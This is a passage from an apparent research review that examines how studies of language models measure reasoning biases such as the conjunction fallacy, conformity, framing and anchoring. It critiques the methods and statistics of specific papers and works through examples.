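Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, used 200 newly written items, none of them conjunction problems. There were 150 cognitive reflection problems, which are short sums with a tempting wrong answer. In one example, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days. The cave is half full after 59 days, but the tempting answer is 30. The other 50 items were semantic illusions, questions that contain a false assumption. A well-known example is "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", which wrongly puts Moses in place of Noah.

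The researchers gave the items to 455 people and ten OpenAI models. The table shows results for the people and the three most capable models.

| Group | Reflection problems, correct (%) | Reflection problems, tempting error (%) | Semantic illusions, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38 | 55 | Not reported |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5 | 80 | 18 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59 | 15 | 74 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96 | 0 | 88 |

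Smaller and older models mostly gave answers that were neither right nor tempting, such as "a lot". Tempting errors became common only once models were good enough to understand the questions.

GPT-3's errors on new items are good evidence that it wasn't just repeating published mistakes word for word. Binz and Schulz had found that it gave the tempting wrong answer to all three canonical reflection problems, so it seems to have erred on both well-known and new items.

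A model that stops making the tempting error may still get the problem wrong. When Hagendorff and colleagues told GPT-3 to use algebra, its tempting errors fell from 80% to 29%. Correct answers rose only from 5% to 28%, while other mistakes rose from 15% to 43%, replacing more than half of the tempting errors that disappeared.

ChatGPT-4's success on new items has several possible explanations. It usually wrote out its reasoning, but it still got 88% of the reflection problems right when told to give only a short answer. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that its training may have included many similar problems. They showed that such exposure can work quickly by giving GPT-3 solved examples. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 2% to 92% after two examples on problems about machines making goods, and from 12% to 92% after seven on the doubling problems.

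GPT-3 could have achieved these gains without understanding either type of problem. The machine problems can be solved by repeating a duration given in the question, and the doubling problems by subtracting one from the total. The semantic illusions have no such formula, so ChatGPT-4's 88% on them is better evidence of a general ability. The illusions are still an imperfect test, because someone who answers "two" to the Moses question may have noticed the slip and politely ignored it.

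### A paired test for token bias

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, tested language models on the conjunction rule with hundreds of generated problems. They say a model has token bias if systematically changing a problem's wording, without changing its logic, shifts the model's answers in a predictable direction.

They wrote each problem in two versions and counted two kinds of pair. Let n₁₂ be the number of pairs in which the model got only the original right, and n₂₁ the number in which it got only the altered version right. Pairs with two right or two wrong answers say nothing about which version is easier. The null hypothesis is that the model is a genuine reasoner that makes only random slips, so the two numbers should be about equal. The test, known as McNemar's test, uses the statistic

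z = (n₂₁ − n₁₂) / √(n₂₁ + n₁₂)

If the null hypothesis is true, z will seldom be far from zero.

In one experiment, the added detail either suited the story or had nothing to do with it. In one example, Kai is a community leader who is passionate about preserving his cultural heritage. The longer option says that he works in law enforcement and either takes part in cultural preservation groups or learns to play the ukulele. Of 400 such pairs, GPT-4o got only the version with the irrelevant detail right in 360 and only the version with the suitable detail right in 5 (z = 355/√365 = 18.6).

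These counts also put limits on GPT-4o's accuracy. In the other 35 pairs, it got both problems right or both wrong. When the detail suited the story, it was therefore right on at most 40 of the 400 problems (10%) and committed the conjunction fallacy on the rest. When the detail did not suit the story, it was right on at least 360 of the 400 (90%).

GPT-4o could have scored high with irrelevant details without knowing the rule. If it chose whichever option suited the story better, it would have picked the longer option when the added detail fit the story and the shorter one when it did not.

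Jiang and colleagues' null hypothesis is too strict to support their conclusion that most language models are not yet genuine reasoners. Suppose a careful person gets 95% of the problems right when the detail is tempting and 99% when it is irrelevant. In 400 pairs, we would expect about 20 in which only the irrelevant version is right and 4 in which only the tempting version is. This gives z = 3.3, so the test would reject the hypothesis that this person reasons. The size of GPT-4o's drop is much more informative than its statistical significance.

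GPT-4o's errors almost disappeared when the prompt included three solved examples, and its scores on the two versions differed by a single problem. The examples may have taught it either the rule or the habit of choosing the option with one event, which would give the right answer on every problem in the set. Jiang and colleagues even told the models, in one of their longer prompts, to choose the single event consistently.

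Another experiment put one solved example, either the Linda problem or a version about a man called Bob, before each of 500 problems. When answering directly, Mistral Large got 286 problems right with the Linda example but wrong with the Bob example, and 18 the other way around. For GPT-4 Turbo the numbers were 110 and 13. GPT-4o did no worse with the Bob example when it answered directly (14 and 18), but it did worse when it worked step by step (64 and 22).

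Jiang and colleagues attribute the drop to the name "Linda", but they changed much more than the name. Bob studied environmental science and, in both options, works for a renewable energy company, so his job suits him in a way that Linda's does not suit her. The right answer also comes first in the Linda example but second in the Bob example, and it comes first in the templates for four of the five kinds of test problem. A model that copied the position of the answer from the example would therefore do well after the Linda example and badly after the Bob example, whatever the names were.

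A puzzle about finding the three fastest of 25 horses is a cleaner test. GPT-4 and Claude did significantly worse when the horses were replaced with other animals, such as bunnies, even though this doesn't change the mathematics.

### When a change of wording improves the answer

A gain on a reworded problem needs as much scrutiny as a drop, though researchers often read a drop as a sign of recitation and a gain as a sign of hidden ability. In *Meaningless is better* (2024), Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr replaced suggestive words with meaningless codes, a method they call hashing. Their problem described a woman with long hair and a colourful coat, reading in the corner of a café. The options were that she is an artist and that she is an artist who likes to read. In the coded version, these became "X is b321" and "X is b321 who 4l5i". Another coded version added neutral descriptions, such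 as "a type of occupation".

With the original wording, none of the 80 responses from four models were correct. In 61 of them, the model chose the artist who likes to read, and in the other 19, Gemini declined to choose. The table shows how many of each model's ten responses were correct after the rewording.

| Model | Codes with descriptions | Codes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3 | 3 |
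| GPT-4 (in Copilot) | 10 | 1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 40 | 13 | 14 |

Adding neutral descriptions while keeping the suggestive words produced no correct answers, so the words seem to have contributed to the error in some models. But the experiment does not show that the models knew the conjunction rule and that the words kept them from applying it. Guessing between two meaningless options would give about 20 correct responses out of 40, and these models gave only 13 or 14.

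The results for individual models support the same conclusion. The rule does not depend on the descriptions, so they should have made no difference if GPT-4 had been applying it. But GPT-4 got ten right with descriptions and one without, while Gemini did the reverse. Gemini also explained one of its wrong answers by saying that the extra code suggested a more specific detail and so made the option more likely, which is the conjunction fallacy even with all the suggestive content removed. Chadimová and colleagues conclude that the method did not correct misunderstandings of the rule.

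The original problem is also an unusually weak test of the rule. The woman is already reading, so almost any artist in her position would like to read. If 95% would, the longer option is 95% as probable as the shorter one. Judging the longer option more probable is still an error, but a much smaller one than in the Linda problem, given how most people imagine Linda.

Chadimová and colleagues also put the description into a table. In that format, Llama 3.1 405B went from no correct answers to ten out of ten when codes replaced the words, while Mistral's model stayed at seven. They tested two reasoning models only with the original words. Gemini 2 Flash Thinking was right every time in both formats, and o3-mini was right six times out of ten with the story and three with the table. Gemini 2 Flash Thinking's answers are better evidence that a model can apply the rule than any of the gains from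 using codes, because the tempting words were still there. But its ten answers in each format all concern a single problem.

### What people take the question to mean

Psychologists disagree about similar gains in people. Far fewer people make the conjunction error when asked for frequencies, such as how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers.

Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig argued that many of the original answers were not reasoning errors. In everyday speech, "probable" can mean plausible or well supported by the story, and "and" doesn't always have its logical meaning. Someone who hears both options may also take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller but not a feminist. Under that reading, if 80% of bank tellers like Linda are active feminists, the second option is four times as probable as the first, and choosing it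 is correct.

Tversky and Kahneman defended their claim that the answers show a bias. They had noticed the effect of frequencies themselves, and thought that some formats make it easier to see that one group is part of the other. They had also tried an option that said Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement, so that people wouldn't take "bank teller" to mean she is not a feminist. Many people still chose the conjunction.

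Other psychologists have suggested that people average the probabilities of the two parts. If Linda has a 5% chance of being a bank teller and an 80% chance of being a feminist, the average is 42.5%, far above the 5% for bank teller alone. On this account, people understand the question but combine the probabilities wrongly.

The frequency format removes the word "probable" and also makes the comparison between the groups easier to see. If errors fall, people may have misunderstood the original question, or they may have understood it and found the new version easier. The "whether or not" wording is more useful because it removes one misreading without asking for numbers.

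The same reasoning can help us decide whether a reworded item for a model is still the same question. It is if each reasonable reading of the original is still available and leads to the same answer. Renaming Linda keeps the question the same, but asking for frequencies changes it because some readings of "probable" are no longer available.

Some of the problems that Jiang and colleagues generated raise the opposite concern. In one, Michelle is extremely hungry and finds her refrigerator empty. The shorter option is that she would buy food at the grocery store, and the longer one adds "because" and a reason. By the rule, the longer option cannot be more probable. But a reader could think the task is to pick the sentence that better completes the story, which might be the longer one. A language model's training may make it especially likely to read the question that way. GPT-4o's errors on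 such problems are therefore weaker evidence of a bias in judging probability than the same number of errors on problems with a plain "and".

### Famous puzzles since 2025

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made famous puzzles trivial by changing a few words. Their version of the Linda problem adds a statement that Linda is active in the feminist movement. It then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the feminist movement, which the description has already answered.

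Given a reworded Linda problem in which neither option was a conjunction, OpenAI's o1 answered that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller. It named the Linda problem, listed the two original options and explained that a conjunction cannot be more probable than one of its parts. This is strong evidence that o1 recited the correction to the original problem here. It also shows that a model can state a rule correctly and still apply it to a problem it doesn't fit.

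The full set contains 97 puzzles. OpenAI's o3 solved 87.6% of the originals and 74.2% of the trivial versions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 93.8% to 62.9%. For 64 of the puzzles, Malek and colleagues also moved the trivial version to a new setting. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on those 64.

| Model | Original | Trivial version | Trivial version in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
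| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |

All the models did better in the new setting, which Malek and colleagues take as evidence that the familiar wording was misleading them. However, their selection of items exaggerates the difference. They told the writers of the trivial versions to check that large models still got them wrong, and to try again if not. For the new settings, they discarded any version that the model writing it could not solve. For o3, the difference is about three puzzles and could easily be chance.

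This objection applies less to the written solutions. Four people read them and found material from the original puzzle in 38 of o1's 97 solutions. In 22 of these, o1 gave a wrong answer and reproduced the original solution almost exactly. The selection of items may have made such cases more common, but it cannot explain why o1's mistakes follow the original solution so closely.

Avena and colleagues report that the newest models they tested in the first half of 2026 no longer made the classic errors on the standard tests. The models had more trouble with the researchers' 20 counterintuitive problems, averaging 59% accuracy. The best model, ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning switched on, reached 84%. On 50 ordinary textbook problems, the average was 96%.

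Avena and colleagues blame misleading intuitions for much of this gap, but some of the problems also require long calculations. In one, two players look under 100 cups in different orders until one of them has seen two coins showing heads, and the solver must find the ratio of their chances of winning. This means adding up many separate cases, so a model could get the answer wrong without having any bias.

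*Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability* contains a disguised Linda problem. Alice has four well-behaved dogs. Three are described as cheerful, well groomed or playful, but the reader learns nothing specific about the fourth, Hercules. Is Hercules more likely to be a bad dog, or a bad but well-groomed dog? The conjunction rule gives the same answer as before, but the conjunction is less tempting here because the reader has to guess what Hercules is like from the other dogs. A model could answer this version correctly and still choose the conjunction when a description fits it as well as Linda's does.

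## Psychology experiments named, disguised or described in the prompt

A model may recognise the Linda problem even when it is disguised, which is one reason each pattern of right and wrong answers has several possible explanations. An experimenter can partly control recognition by telling the model which experiment it is in. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Joy Bose did this with five classic psychology experiments and also ran each one with invented content.

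### Four versions of each experiment

In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, a person says which of three lines is as long as a reference line. The answer is obvious, but several others secretly working with the experimenter first give the same wrong answer aloud. People go along with the group on roughly 37% of such trials. In Bose's text version, five scripted participants wrote the same wrong answer in a shared transcript before the model answered.

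Bose varied two things:

- The name. In the named version, the prompt told the model that it was taking part in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment. In the unnamed version, the prompt presented the same task as a routine exercise, without any psychological terms.
- The content. The model got either the textbook task or an invented equivalent, such as matching strings of symbols instead of lines. Bose calls the invented versions counterfactual, but they are novel items, since only the content changes and the rule stays the same.

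Comparing the named and unnamed versions of one task shows how much the name affects the model's answers. The effect of familiar details can be measured by keeping the name and replacing the textbook content with invented content. The unnamed version with invented content comes closest to giving psychologists the subject they want, one who has never heard of the experiment.

The table shows four of the five experiments with gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The figures for framing and sunk cost are percentage-point differences between two versions of a choice. The anchoring index runs from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the model repeats the number it was shown).

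| Effect | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity (%) | 0 | 83.3 | 0 | 39.2 | 37 |
| Framing (points) | 2.0 | 61.9 | 1.9 | 78.7 | 50 |
| Sunk cost (points) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| Anchoring index | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.49 |

Bose tested other models only on conformity, so the other three rows may describe the habits of a single model.

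### Conformity

gpt-oss-120B never conformed unless the prompt named the experiment. With the name, it conformed in 83.3% of 120 responses to the textbook task, more than twice the human rate. In some of these responses it gave the correct answer first and then wrote that it would follow the group, so it had probably not misjudged the lines.

But the name contains the word "conformity", which the model may have taken as a hint about what to do. Bose suggests testing this by giving the model the Asch task with a wrong label, such as telling it that the study is about anchoring. Conformity should disappear if the word was the hint, but remain if the model recognises the experiment from the transcript and then plays its part. Nobody has run this test. The unnamed textbook version is already some evidence against the second explanation, because gpt-oss-120B never conformed in it, even though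 it has everything that makes the Asch experiment recognisable except the name.

The rate under the same name fell to 39.2% on invented content. About half of the effect therefore depended on the familiar lines, and the rest carried over to a task that no textbook describes.

Two Llama models from Meta almost never conformed, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. Bose then added a sentence to the prompt describing the model as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony. With this persona and the experiment's name, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of responses to the textbook task, but in only 3.8% with invented content. Since the name and persona stayed the same, the drop is good evidence that the effect depended on the textbook details, as we would expect if the model were recalling the experiment. With the same persona, gpt-oss-120B fell only from 96.7% to 85.8%.

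Bose did not match the two tasks for difficulty. When the Llama models worked alone, they made mistakes on up to 10% of the symbol strings, while gpt-oss-120B made almost none. Difficulty probably did not cause Llama 3.3 70B's drop, though, since a subject who is unsure of the answer has more reason to follow the group.

The persona is a bigger problem for attributing the 46.2% to social pressure, because telling a model to value group harmony comes close to telling it to agree. In another of Bose's experiments, a scripted partner asked for a burdensome favour, sometimes after doing the model a favour first. With the agreeable persona, the model said yes every time, and with a sceptical persona it almost never did, whatever the partner had done before. The persona determined the answer, so the experiment could not measure the effect of the earlier favour.

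### Framing and the learned script

The textbook framing problem concerns a disease that threatens 600 people. In the gain wording, one programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The loss wording describes the same programmes by their deaths, so that under the first one 400 people die for certain. Most people choose the sure option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. The size of the effect is:

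framing effect = P(sure option, gain wording) − P(sure option, loss wording)

When the prompt named the experiment, gpt-oss-120B chose the sure option in 99.4% of responses to the gain wording and 37.5% of responses to the loss wording, a difference of 61.9 percentage points. In the invented version, about a logistics failure, the difference was 78.7 points.

Without the name, the model chose the sure option nearly every time under both wordings. A preference that strong can hide a framing effect. A drop from 99.9% to 98%, for example, is only 1.9 points but changes the odds about twentyfold. Bose's sceptical persona brought the unnamed rates down to around 50%, where a framing effect would have had room to show. The difference on the textbook problem was still only 3.7 points, and on the invented one it was 14.4 points in the opposite direction to a framing effect. So gpt-oss-120B probably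 had no ordinary framing effect for the name to bring out.

The effect was larger for the invented logistics story, which is evidence against recall because that story has no published result. The model could instead have learned a general script for framing experiments, in which people play safe with gains and gamble with losses. That script would fit both stories.

A script can also produce a larger effect than the human one. If a model reproduced the published percentages, the difference between the two wordings would be about 50 points. If it acted out the typical participant in every response, the difference would be 100 points, because the typical participant chooses the safe option under one wording and the gamble under the other. Both of gpt-oss-120B's named results lie between these figures. Bose suggests that remembered details may limit the script's effect on the textbook problem,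 and that nothing limits it on the invented one.

The sceptical persona is further evidence that the model was responding to the expected result. When the prompt included this persona and named the experiment, the effect reversed, to −31.9 points on the textbook problem and −45.6 on the invented one. A participant who knows what the experimenter expects can do the opposite. If the loss wording had simply made gambling more attractive, a sceptical character would have had no obvious reason to gamble more when the options were worded as gains.

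The model may show the framing effect because it recognises a test, rather than because it is following the script. A wrong label could also help separate these explanations. If any announcement of a psychology experiment brings out the effect, awareness of a test is enough, but if only the word "framing" does, the model is drawing on what it has learned about framing experiments. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes another method, which changes a model's internal activity to make it show more or less awareness of being tested. If the framing effect survived with this awareness turned down, that would favour the script.

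All of this evidence comes from one disease story and one logistics story. The 17-point gap between them is probably too large to be sampling noise, but it may come from something particular to the logistics story. It would take many stories of each kind to show that invented content in general strengthens the effect.

### Naming an experiment is not always enough

People who have already put money into a failing project are more likely to continue it, although the money is gone either way. In the studies that Bose uses for comparison, this sunk cost effect is about 35 percentage points. gpt-oss-120B did not show it. The difference was at most 1.9 points in all twelve combinations of name, content and persona.

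The prompts said that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective, so the model may have followed this advice. But the right answer in the Asch task was just as plain, and naming that experiment was enough to make the model answer wrongly. A model that acted out every experiment named in its prompt should also have shown a sunk cost effect, as well as anchoring on familiar facts, where the index stayed at exactly zero. Acting out the named experiment therefore explains two of the four effects. The sunk cost effect may be missing because popular writing presents sunk cost as a mistake that sensible people avoid, so the script a model learns may end with the right decision. The experiment does not test this guess.

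Other work suggests that having read about an experiment is not enough to reproduce its result. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 12 classic studies, many of which the models had probably read about, and found only limited and inconsistent agreement with the human results. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 models with people on 258 experiments. On the text experiments, the squared correlation between a model's average answers and people's was at most 0.59, compared with 0.93 between two halves of the human participants. Most of these experiments are far less famous than Asch's, so the comparison is weak evidence about the best-known ones.

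Human participants also pick up hints about what an experimenter expects, which psychologists call demand characteristics. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test with over 12,000 people in which telling participants the hypothesis did not change the effects. In the Asch task, gpt-oss-120B's conformity rose from 0% to 83.3% when the prompt named the experiment. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but the contrast suggests that researchers shouldn't assume such information affects a model as little as it may affect people.

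Naming the experiment can also change whether the model answers. Bose's fifth experiment asked the model to divide points between its own group and another, with the groups formed on a trivial basis. In the textbook version, which groups people by whether they prefer the painter Klee or Kandinsky, naming the experiment raised gpt-oss-120B's refusal rate from 14.4% to 23.8%. In the invented version, where a coin toss decides the groups, naming it lowered the rate from 19.4% to 10.0%. Bose suggests that the name made clear that dividing points between fictional groups was harmless. Any measure of favouritism covers only the remaining responses, which are a differently selected sample in each condition.

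### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to move toward a number that someone has just seen. Researchers show the same question with a high number and with a low one, and compare how far the estimates move:

anchoring index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect on the estimate, and an index of 1 means the estimate moved as far as the anchor did. In people, the index is about 0.49.

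On general-knowledge questions, gpt-oss-120B's median anchoring index was 0, whether or not the prompt named the experiment and whichever persona it used. On questions about invented commodities, the median was between 0.90 and 1.01. Bose used medians because in 3 to 4% of the invented cases the model rejected a very small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude larger. The result could be read as a strong anchoring bias that familiar questions hide, but Bose points out that it could equally be sensible behaviour, because the anchor was the only information the model had about an invented commodity.

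The standard rule for combining two uncertain estimates makes this precise. Suppose someone has a prior guess, made before seeing the anchor, and treats the anchor as a second estimate of the same quantity. The variance of each, which is the square of its standard deviation, measures how uncertain it is. If both have bell-shaped errors that are independent of each other, the best combined estimate is:

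estimate = (1 − w) × prior guess + w × anchor

w = prior variance / (prior variance + anchor variance)

The less certain the prior guess, the more weight the anchor gets. Suppose the prior guess is 500 with a standard deviation of 30, and the anchor has a standard deviation of 40. Then w = 900/(900 + 1,600) = 0.36. An anchor of 800 gives an estimate of 608, and an anchor of 300 gives 428. The anchoring index is (608 − 428)/(800 − 300) = 0.36, the same as w. This holds for any pair of anchors, because subtracting one estimate from the other cancels out the prior guess.

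The index therefore measures how much weight the anchor received, and the rule gives the weight it should have received. The next table shows the correct weight for an anchor with a standard deviation of 10.

| Standard deviation of the prior guess | Weight on the anchor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

People should ignore the anchor if they know the answer and more or less repeat it if they have no idea. Bose's two results match this. An index of 0.90 or more is right for anyone whose own guess is at least three times as uncertain as the anchor, and a model asked about a commodity that doesn't exist should be far more uncertain than that.

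By the same rule, anchoring is a mistake when a model gives weight to a number that it has reason to think is irrelevant. A number from a roulette wheel, for example, carries no information about the quantity, so the anchor variance is effectively infinite and w should be zero.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, compared the two cases directly, using 50 factual questions and anchors 1.5 times too high or too low. The prompt attributed the same number either to an unrelated random-number generator or to a reliable reference source. Jhang calculated the index on a logarithmic scale, so it compares ratios instead of differences.

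For OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the index was −0.03 with the random number and about 0.43 with the reliable source. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, it was 0.02 and 0.49. Both models gave the number weight only when the prompt gave them a reason to, as the rule requires. The results for gpt-oss-120B, the model that Bose tested, were too noisy to show whether it did the same, because the 95% interval for its index with the random number ran from −0.94 to 0.98.

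### A test with partial knowledge

Bose concludes that gpt-oss-120B lacks the middle range found in people, who rely partly on an anchor when they know part of the answer. But the experiment used only questions that the model could answer and questions that nobody could, so it did not test the middle range. Jhang's averages of 0.43 and 0.49 do not show whether other models have a middle range either, because a model that copied the reliable source on half the questions and ignored it on the other half would also average about 0.5.

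Bose proposes a test with graded knowledge, which could work like this:

1. Collect questions that range from well known to obscure, such as the populations of large cities, small towns and villages.
2. Ask each question many times without an anchor, to estimate how uncertain the model's own guess is.
3. Add an anchor from a source whose accuracy the prompt states, and compare the index with w for each question.
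4. Repeat the questions with the same numbers, now attributed to a random-number generator.

If the model uses the anchor sensibly, the index in step 3 should climb gradually as the questions become more obscure, and the index in step 4 should stay near zero. A positive index in step 4 on partly known questions would clearly show bias, because the model knows enough to make a useful guess and the random number adds no information. Invented quantities are less useful here, because a model that must give a figure for something it knows nothing about has no better answer than the number in the prompt, even if that number is random.

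The second step is the hardest to get right because a model can give the same wrong guess every time, and the small spread of its answers would then make it look certain. Its typical error on similar questions would be a better guide to how much weight to give its own guess.

### Other people's choices in the prompt

The anchoring studies put a number in the prompt, whereas Yechiam and Tarabeih put in other people's choices and tested whether GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 would adopt them. They invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that exchanged one to one.

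In the first study, the prompt said that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, and gave three more examples of the same kind. This implies that they value Tenits more, since they accept fewer units to get them. In the second study, the prompt said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. People who valued the currencies equally would make the same choice, because 12 is more than 11. Yechiam and Tarabeih swapped the two currencies in half of the sessions.

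The models then chose for themselves between a lottery and a sure amount. The lottery paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability, and the sure amount was 10, 8 or 5 units of one currency. The models favoured the currency that people had chosen, about as strongly in the second study as in the first. In its explanations in the second study, GPT-4o always wrote that people preferred that currency.

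Yechiam and Tarabeih call this inference logically incorrect, which seems too strong. In one of the prompt's examples, people chose 413 Tenits over 407 Tanas, and anyone who valued a Tana more than 1.5% above a Tenit would have chosen the Tanas. The examples therefore rule out all but the weakest preferences for Tanas, while any preference for Tenits is consistent with them. If, for illustration, one in five possible preferences for Tanas were weak enough to fit, the reported choices would be 1/0.2 = 5 times as likely under a preference for Tenits as under a preference for Tanas. The prompt also said that people tend to treat the two currencies differently, which nearly rules out indifference, so GPT-4o's reading of it was reasonable.

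The sure amount of 5 units gives clearer evidence of a mistake. The lottery always pays 10 units, and the currencies exchange one to one, so taking 5 throws away half the money. In 17% of sessions in the first study, the model took the 5 units when they came in the popular currency but not when they came in the other one. The figure was 37.5% when the sure amount was 10 units and following other people cost nothing. So the models imitated people less when imitation cost more, but some still did it when it cost them half the money.

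### Loss aversion that follows the study

In their third study, Yechiam and Tarabeih gave models prompts describing an invented experiment in which people accepted or rejected coin-toss bets. Each bet could win $6 or lose between $2 and $7. Some prompts described loss-averse people, and others described gain-seeking people, most of whom accepted even the bet that could win or lose $6. The models then accepted or rejected the same bets. The strength of loss aversion, λ, is the weight of a loss divided by the weight of an equal gain, so a λ of 1 means that the two count the same.

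| Behaviour described in the prompt | GPT-4o's λ | Qwen 2.5's λ |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-averse, 10,583 people | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| Loss-averse, 43 people | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| Gain-seeking, 10,583 people | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| Gain-seeking, 43 people | 1.07 | 0.93 |

The size of the invented experiment hardly affected the models' answers, and Yechiam and Tarabeih take this as a sign of shallow copying. But 43 people are enough to tell these two groups apart. In the loss-averse group, 25% accepted the bet that wins or loses $6, compared with 65% in the gain-seeking group. With 43 people, the standard error of the 25% figure is about 7 percentage points, so a careful reader would draw nearly the same conclusion from the small sample as from the large one. An experiment with five people, or with a smaller difference between the groups, would better test whether the models account for sample size.

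GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 in the control condition of the study on reading loss aversion research, where it was given no paper. Yechiam and Tarabeih describe this as a very minor bias, but it may not be a bias at all. They calculate λ from the largest loss that the model accepted and the smallest that it refused. A neutral player who accepts a possible loss of $5 but turns down the even bet gets (6/5 + 6/6)/2 = 1.10. If the same player takes the even bet but refuses a loss of $7, the result is (6/6 + 6/7)/2 = 0.93. A neutral player could make either choice on the even bet, so any score from 0.93 to 1.10 is compatible with no loss aversion. GPT-4o's score without a paper falls in that range, as do both models' scores after reading about gain-seeking people.

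GPT-4o's λ rose to 1.79 when it was given the abstract that reported the strongest loss aversion, and was 1.52 when it was given the full text of the same paper.

### Held by the model or taken from the prompt

A model that has a bias should show it when the prompt doesn't suggest it, and should keep at least some of it when the prompt suggests the opposite. GPT-4o's loss aversion fails the first test. It appeared when the prompt described loss-averse people or presented research on them, and was otherwise absent or too small to measure. gpt-oss-120B's framing effect and conformity also fail the first test, because both appeared only when the prompt named the experiment.

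The models do seem to adopt what the prompt describes, and the strength of this tendency can be measured in the same way as anchoring. The two most extreme abstracts reported λ values of 1.96 and 1.07, a difference of 0.89. GPT-4o's own λ differed by 0.74 depending on which of the two it was given, or about 83% of that difference. The share was 14% for Qwen 2.5, and 49% for GPT-4o when it was given the full papers. These shares depend on the model and on how much text surrounds the finding, and the instruction to use only the information provided probably raised them. The third study is better evidence of a tendency to imitate, because it only described what other people had done and asked for a decision.

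Such a tendency is a bias only if the model should have ignored the information. Someone choosing a bet for an unknown person has good reason to consider what most people choose. In the currency studies, Yechiam and Tarabeih asked the models about their own preferences, so other people's choices were less relevant. But a model with no settled preference between two invented currencies may have no other basis for choosing, much like gpt-oss-120B with its invented commodities.

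When GPT-4o decided on all the bets together instead of one after another, the described behaviour affected its answers only where the possible gain and loss were equal, so imitation did not lower the average payoff. Having the whole list may have made it easier to identify bets that were plainly worth taking. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 both date from 2024 and do not write out their reasoning by default, so a current reasoning model might identify those bets even when it gets them one at a time.

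## Bias scores across many wordings of the same problem

gpt-oss-120B's framing effect appeared with only two stories. To call such an effect a bias of the model, a researcher needs results from many stories and has to say what those stories are a sample of.

### Why wordings are a sample

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised studies that tested people on a few words or sentences and drew conclusions about language in general, a mistake he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells Clark's thought experiment. Suppose people spell nouns and verbs equally well overall. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests many people on them and finds that the nouns are significantly easier. Another experimenter picks different words and finds that the verbs are significantly easier. Both results may hold up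 with new participants tested on the same words, but both conclusions about nouns and verbs in general are false.

The error comes from the choice of words, so testing more people would not reduce it. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) point out that there are far too many possible sentences to list, so language materials have to be a sample, and the same is true of vignettes. When the subject is a language model, repeated responses take the place of participants, and thousands of responses to one vignette give no information about others.

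Ball and colleagues got contradictory results of this kind when they asked GPT-4 to count the mangoes in lists of mangoes and peaches, using 500 lists per condition. Raising the share of mangoes from about 50% to 70% lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 61.2% to 31.8% on lists of 15 items, but raised it from 12.4% to 19.0% on lists of 30. Both differences are statistically significant. An experimenter who tested only one of these list lengths would conclude that common items are either harder or easier to count, depending on the length.

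The wording of the question also mattered. When Ball and colleagues put the question after the list instead of before it, accuracy on lists of 15 rose from 61.2% to 88.6%. The usual margin of error for 500 trials is about 4 points, which Ball and colleagues call a lower bound because it leaves out the variation between wordings. Many evaluations do not even measure the variation between repeated responses. According to *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), most of them use one prompt, run the model once and treat the output as its behaviour under that prompt.

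Treating wordings as a random sample is still an assumption, because nobody can draw at random from all possible framing problems. Researchers write the problems, often by adapting earlier ones, so those in a study probably resemble one another more than framing problems in general do. If so, the calculated error is too small, and the result applies at most to problems written in the same way.

### Five wordings and two standard errors

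Suppose a researcher writes five wordings of a framing problem, each with a gain version and a loss version, and collects 100 responses to each version. The framing effects are 40, 5, 0, −5 and 10 percentage points, with a mean of 10.

If the researcher ignores the wordings and pools the responses, there are 500 trials in each condition. When the rates are near 50%, the standard error of the difference is:

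√(0.5 × 0.5/500 + 0.5 × 0.5/500) = 3.2 points

The mean effect is more than three standard errors from zero, so the result looks firm.

The researcher could instead treat each wording as one observation. The five effects differ from their mean by 30, −5, −10, −15 and 0, and the squares of these differences add up to 1,250. This gives:

standard deviation = √(1,250/4) = 17.7 points

standard error = 17.7/√5 = 7.9 points

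The mean is now only about 1.3 standard errors from zero. The 95% interval runs from −12 to 32 points, so the data are consistent with either no effect or a large bias.

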